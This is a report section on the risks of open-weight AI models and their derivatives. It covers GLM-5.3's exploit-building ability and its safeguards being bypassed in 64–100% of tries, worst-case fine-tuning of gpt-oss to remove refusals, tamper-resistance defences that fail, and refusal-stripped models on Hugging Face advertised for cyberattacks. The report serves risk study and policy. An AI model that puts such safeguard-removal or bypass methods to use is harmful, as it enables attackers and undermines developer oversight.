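The clearest recent evidence of risk comes from computer security. On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to evaluate the model's safety and harden it, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

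A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published an analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack software. Vonk gives the results of two tests:

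| Task | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take full control of how an open-source program runs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

Differences this small could be chance. GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3's announcement, scored zero on the second test, as did Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sees this as crossing a threshold, though four successes are too few to measure the jump precisely. A longer trial is more persuasive. In one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

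In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, succeeding 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. A company that hosts its models can add filters around them, so the difference probably reflects how each company released its models as well as how it trained them. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports Anthropic's account of the model's abilities, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

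Nathan Lambert replied on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert considers this an argument against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attackers have no reason to disclose which model they used. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

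### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate such risks before it released its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Besides testing the version it planned to publish, it trained a private copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such tests reported before release.

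OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

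*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff and more than a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a frontier open-weight model from scratch. After further training, the model being tested refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability, so the tests measured how much harm a model without refusals might enable.

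In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High capability level. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access. In cybersecurity, it never outperformed o3. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of professional-level security puzzles.

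OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. This is better evidence than a refusal rate, but it only sets a lower limit on the danger. Wallace and colleagues had small datasets and simple tools, and most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. An attacker can also combine the same weights with better tools released years later.

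Few others could run this kind of test. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, specialist data and outside biology evaluators. Someone who merges models on a laptop and publishes the result has to rely on whatever tests the original developer ran.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before pretraining

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Their filter first searched every document for listed terms. In one version, a small language model then checked the documents with at least two matches, to avoid removing harmless biology. A stricter version removed every document with at least two matches, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

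The filtered models answered far fewer questions correctly than the unfiltered one on a public multiple-choice test, whose questions are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They showed no noticeable loss on general tests. This effect largely lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

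Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either. When O'Brien and colleagues tried it, the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that scrambles an already trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But the developer has to do it before pretraining, so adding it to an existing model would mean repeating the most expensive stage. Filtering also removes some legitimate science. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps, which take about 17 hours on two processors, are not many for a determined attacker. They expect the attacker to have more trouble getting good training data, since the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

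Filtered models can still use facts that someone gives them, and they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. Filtering also seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests.

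OpenAI had less encouraging results after roughly halving the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction, and found no clear difference on biology tests. Halving the data may leave enough for a model to learn the topic, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to remove the topic entirely.

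Filtering pretraining data is also less useful for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3's developer trained it to find vulnerabilities after pretraining, and filtering cannot remove a skill that the developer deliberately teaches later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a gap in the evidence.

### Training against tampering

Many researchers have tried to make refusals themselves harder to remove. One common approach simulates an attack during safety training. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\theta'$ for the weights after a short simulated attack, training minimizes

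$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$$

The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. The second penalizes weights that would become harmful after the simulated attack, and $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts. Some methods instead use $R$ to make the attacked model useless. Both approaches simulate a limited number of steps, and a real attacker can continue past them.

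Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and found this kind of limit in all of them. They tested six on four models, including Zephyr, at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. Every model ended up more harmful than it was at release, with an average increase of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

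The defences failed to different degrees. One, VAA, kept Zephyr's score low throughout. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, and that loss makes it less useful to an attacker.

Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness with a wider range of attacks. All 21 models they tested, including five with added defences, reached at least 0.74 in the worst case. The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with versions defended by CRL, which separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless content, and by TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks.

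| Version | Harmfulness after harmless tuning | Worst harmfulness after tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.35 | 0.88 | 45 |
| CRL | 0.26 | 0.87 | 45 |
| TAR | – | 0.76 | 18 |

TAR gave modest protection but greatly reduced model ability, although 8 points of the drop in MMLU-Pro came from answers in the wrong format. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered Llama models' scores to 7 to 9%, about the level expected from guessing on a test with ten options, and still did not prevent tampering.

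CRL's lower score after harmless tuning suggests a more realistic use for these methods, which is to keep hobbyists from weakening refusals by accident. In a much weaker test, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a carefully adjusted defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer could reasonably use such training against accidents as long as the model stays useful, but it offers little protection against someone determined to remove the refusals.

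### Marginal risk in 2026

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models and existing tools such as web search already make possible. A dangerous answer adds little risk if a library book already contains it. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to gpt-oss when it checked whether other open models already had comparable biological knowledge.

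How much an open model adds to attackers' abilities depends on what they could already use. For cyberattacks, Claude Mythos Preview is a poor baseline for GLM-5.3 because most attackers had no access to it. They could use closed models with working safeguards or earlier open models such as GLM-5.2. Anthropic's results suggest that GLM-5.3 added a meaningful ability compared with either of these. The next open model of equal skill will add much less because GLM-5.3 is already available.

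Wallace and colleagues warned that successive releases could each add a small marginal risk and together reach a dangerous level, so they recommended judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Open models also trail closed ones by less than they used to. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that its cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Defenders can use this time to repair software. Those with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but a shorter gap leaves less time to fix them.

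In biology, the best published evidence still suggests that gpt-oss poses a small marginal risk, but that evidence dates from 2025 and covers one family of models. Kapoor's argument is therefore still useful for comparing releases, but it no longer justifies a general presumption that open weights add little risk.

Most hobbyist derivatives seem to add little risk beyond that of the parent model. Tuning a small chat model on general preference pairs may change its tone and how often it refuses, but adds little dangerous knowledge. If the parent's weights are public, an attacker could remove the refusals anyway. A ready-made model without refusals still helps people who could not remove them themselves, and that matters more when the parent can build working exploits than when it is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

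## Who answers for a derivative model

If a derivative model causes harm, those who might be responsible include the developer of the base model, whoever tuned or merged the derivative, the site that hosts it and the person who used it. A merge of merges can have dozens of ancestors, some of which are no longer online, and its maker may be anonymous. Licences, platform rules and European law each assign some duties, but several of these duties can only be enforced if the model's lineage is known.

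### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the lineages of the 1.86 million models then on the Hugging Face Hub. They downloaded every model's metadata and its model card, if it had one. In the metadata, an uploader can name the model's parent and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The researchers built family trees by linking each model to any parent its uploader had named.

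IBM's Granite 3.1 family had 147 members over five generations. Eighteen models came directly from the base, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants. In other families, the chain from the base model to its latest descendant was nearly 40 generations long.

The researchers then compared model metadata and found, as expected, that models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If uploaders changed the metadata at random, each fine-tune would be closer to its parent than to the other fine-tune, so uploaders must tend to make the same changes. For example, parents often list many languages, while their fine-tunes list a few or only English.

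These trees contain only the parents that uploaders declared. In the leaderboard disputes, some makers had left out a parent or named the wrong one, so the trees probably miss many links that matter most. Laufer and colleagues also treated different sizes of the same release as separate families, and warn that changes to the site's forms can look like changes in developers' behavior.

A model's lineage cannot be traced past a missing link. If every maker has a 90% chance of naming the parent correctly, the full lineage is intact in 35% of cases after ten generations and in 12% after twenty.

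### Licences that loosen

A model's licence sets the terms on which other people may use, change and share it. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that they differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000.

They then ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from an earlier licence to a later one. 84% of the changes fit this ranking, compared with the roughly half that would fit if the changes had no consistent direction. The first eight licences, which include Google's Gemma licence and four versions of Meta's Llama licence, all restrict how people may use a model. Most of the last eight are much more permissive, though one prohibits commercial use.

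The Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on a copy of the agreement. It also prohibits certain uses, such as sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, and neither contains such terms. Uploaders also switched from a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use to MIT, which lets anyone sell the model.

An uploader cannot normally grant rights that the parent's developer kept. A company that downloads a Gemma derivative labelled MIT and builds a product on it could therefore break Google's terms without having seen them. Some licence changes are allowed, because developers can relicense their own models and a permissive licence usually allows stricter terms on a derivative. Laufer and colleagues did not count how many of the 48,000 changes broke the parent's terms.

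They infer that developers care more about openness than about the risk of legal action. That risk is probably small for a hobbyist, because the parent model's developer would have to find the derivative, identify the person behind the username and decide that a lawsuit was worth the cost. Whether copyright protects model weights at all is also unsettled. Asking Hugging Face to take down the files is cheaper, but it does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

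Merges make this harder, because the maker has to follow the terms of every parent. If one parent allows any use and the other prohibits commercial use, nobody may sell the merge without permission. The licence data in the study allows only one licence per model, so even a careful uploader has to explain the rest in the model card.

### Shorter and more automatic model cards

About a third of the models had no model card. The median card was 2,073 characters long, or roughly 240 words. Nearly all models with a declared parent or child had a card, but the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters. Around 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

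Text generated automatically by a training program can accurately report the base model, the learning rate and how the loss changed. But the program has no information about what the tuned model is for, whether the preference data contained test questions, or whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

A short card also does less damage if it links to a good card for the parent model, where users can read the parent's warnings. But tuning may have changed the behaviour those warnings cover, so users also need an account of what the maker changed, which is what an automatic card is most likely to lack.

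When a model card omits the datasets and earlier models used to make a model, the people who built them get no credit from it. They also do not know whom to warn when they find a mistake. After users discovered TruthfulQA questions in Nectar, they had to work out which models were affected from model names, old model cards and forum posts.

### The European Union's compute test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

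The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An amendment that summer postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 but left the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026).

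A person who modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. This fallback threshold is a hundred times higher for models with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

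Zephyr is a useful test case because Mistral AI has not published how much computation it used for Mistral 7B, so the fallback threshold applies. Zephyr's DPO stage took at most 64 processor-hours on A100s, each of which can do at most 312 trillion operations per second. The upper limit is therefore

$$64 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{19}$$

The table compares this with other modifications from earlier sections. The figure for further pretraining is based on an assumed six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb.

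| Modification | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two 7-billion-parameter models | $2.1 \times 10^{10}$ | Practically zero |
| Labonne's one-hour DPO run with an adapter | At most $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.003% |
| Zephyr's DPO stage | At most $7.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.2% |
| Pretraining a 15-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens | $9 \times 10^{21}$ | 27% |

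A hobbyist's DPO run therefore uses hundreds or thousands of times less compute than the threshold. A merge involves no training, and the compute it uses would be negligible even if the Commission counted it. Even a lineage of twenty runs the size of Zephyr's would add up to only about 4% of the threshold.

Even large projects can stay below the threshold. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 500 billion, a quarter as many, to make Code Llama. An outside company that did that further training would not have become a provider under this test.

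The Act may not apply to many hobbyists anyway, because it covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A high threshold also spares thousands of individuals from legal paperwork for small changes. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. Someone can remove a model's refusals for tens of dollars, using far less computation than the threshold. The original developer still has duties for the base model, but its documentation doesn't describe how the derivative behaves, and nobody has a provider's duty to document the change.

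### Models without refusals on the Hub

The hosting site's rules therefore matter more to most hobbyists than the AI Act does. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In November 2026, a dispute arose over how the company applies the policy.

Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a news report of 11 November, found that in July the Hub had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their refusals or other restrictions removed. Several derivatives on the site were advertised for offensive cyberattacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes.

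By early October, Hugging Face had removed one derivative of GLM-5.3 that its maker openly marketed for cyberattacks. The same account still offered other models without refusals, including another version of GLM-5.3 that people could download after accepting conditions. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed only that model.

The policy's wording may explain some of the difference, because it covers models designed for harmful purposes, and a model that answers every question is not necessarily designed for one. But the wording does not explain why several models that advertised such a purpose stayed up. Judging a model by its description also gives uploaders a reason to leave the purpose out, much as the old leaderboard gave people a reason not to label their merges.

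*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the dispute, includes critics who differ in how strongly they object to hosting these models. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warns that open-weight models are approaching the best closed ones and have no safeguards, which makes them attractive to malicious users. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, considers the possible benefits too small to justify the risk, because nobody can control a model after its release. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in giving the models away and wants a discussion of Hugging Face's hosting policy, but he accepts that the models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

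Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls safety training censorship. He told Transformer that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine", and he says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody in the dispute offered data on who downloads these models, so his claim and the opposite one are equally hard to check.

Andrew Arditi helped establish the science behind such tools with a 2024 paper on how models represent refusal. "I honestly feel a bit torn", he told Transformer. He wants researchers to look for a middle ground between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, so that people can customize a model without removing every safeguard. This would help, for example, a novelist who wants a convincing villain.

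The Hub has a clearer case for screening when a file contains ordinary malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories that found five malicious ones, which people or programs had downloaded 2,428 times. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but that one of the files was still available on another site. Hardly anyone defends hosting malware, and a program can search files for it. Screening models for missing refusals is harder because people disagree about whether the Hub should host those models.

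### Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the company that decides these questions, may soon have a new owner. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy it for $12.93 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform. Huang promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware.

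Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by 4 December. Nvidia still aimed to close in the first half of 2027 and needed approval from regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). In October, the US Justice Department was looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and let it harm rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal* (2026), which cites Reuters.

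Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and Huang describes it as the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub. More downloads and derivatives are good for its business, which could make it reluctant to remove popular models. But it also has more money for screening and testing than Hugging Face has had on its own, and Huang mentions safety and model evaluation among the things it could improve. He does not say in his announcement what would happen to models without refusals.

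### The American debate over open weights

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, mainly because of competition from China. Thirty-two technology companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, responded with a joint statement (summarized in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026) against premature restrictions. They argued that open weights lower costs, reduce dependence on a few providers and give defenders the same abilities as attackers. They also acknowledged that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

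*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed they were missing, and that Anthropic had still not signed by 29 July. Masnick strongly opposes restrictions and points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) similarly argues that the fears have at least as much to do with domestic competition as with safety. Both sides have commercial motives, since Nvidia gains from open models and Anthropic competes with them. Those motives are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't settle whether the risks are real.

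The administration's August framework asks makers of the most capable closed models to submit them voluntarily for government testing before release. The framework exempts open models from US companies, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The testing would not cover a hobbyist's derivative either, because it applies only to closed models.

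Congress has concentrated on where models come from. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Any rule based on origin is hard to apply to derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen is the most common starting point for them, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a model that someone in Ohio tuned from Qwen is Chinese or American. Officials would often have only the uploader's word for which model it was tuned from.

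Legal scholars have looked for other ways to regulate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

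### Comparing four norms

Developers and platforms could adopt better practices without waiting for a law. The table compares four possible norms, using cases from this and earlier sections.

| Norm | Who pays | What it could have prevented | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared lineage | Uploaders, a little; the platform, if it checks | Test questions spreading unnoticed through merges | Deliberate removal of refusals |
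| Staged access | The original developer and everyone who has to wait | Some exposure to new cyberattack abilities before defenders could prepare | Anything people do after the weights are public |
| Platform screening | The platform, and users whose models it removes by mistake | Most of the 2,428 malware downloads | Copies on other sites |
| Safety tests for derivatives | Uploaders or the platform | Refusals weakening without anyone noticing | Abilities that appear only with better tools or more training |

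Declaring a model's lineage is the easiest safeguard, since an uploader can name the parent models and preference data in a few minutes. If the makers of the winter 2023–24 models had done this consistently, Hugging Face could have flagged every descendant of a contaminated model as soon as it confirmed the problem, and CultriX could have checked MistralTrix's ancestry before publishing it.

Hugging Face could also verify some declarations automatically. A fine-tune's weights usually stay close to its parent's, so comparing the two could reveal a wrongly declared base model with little computation, but it would not show which preference data the maker used.

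Under staged access, a developer gives a model to selected testers or defenders first and publishes the weights later, or not at all. It is the only one of the four that takes effect before anyone can copy the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was a short version of it, and a longer one would have given software companies more time to repair flaws. Staged access mostly burdens people with no harmful plans, including hobbyists and researchers who cannot get onto a list of trusted testers. Delaying a small chat model with no dangerous abilities has little benefit.

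Platform screening works best against files that are harmful in themselves. Screening out models without refusals would stop only people who cannot remove refusals on their own. The platform would also need to publish a standard for removing models, or its removals would be as unexplained as the one in October.

Safety tests vary enormously in cost. Hobbyists could not run a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, so requiring one would end most amateur publishing. A basic refusal test is much cheaper. If it took ten minutes on one processor, testing all of the roughly 2,500 models added to the Hub each day would keep about 17 processors running continuously. Many of those models do not generate text and would not need the test, and the platform could start with the popular ones because downloads are so concentrated.

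With such a test, the maker of a role-play model would learn that tuning had weakened its refusals, and users could compare its score with the parent's. The test should not become a condition for publishing, because some people have good reasons to want fewer refusals. The platform would have to keep the prompts private and replace them regularly so that uploaders couldn't train a model to refuse only those prompts.
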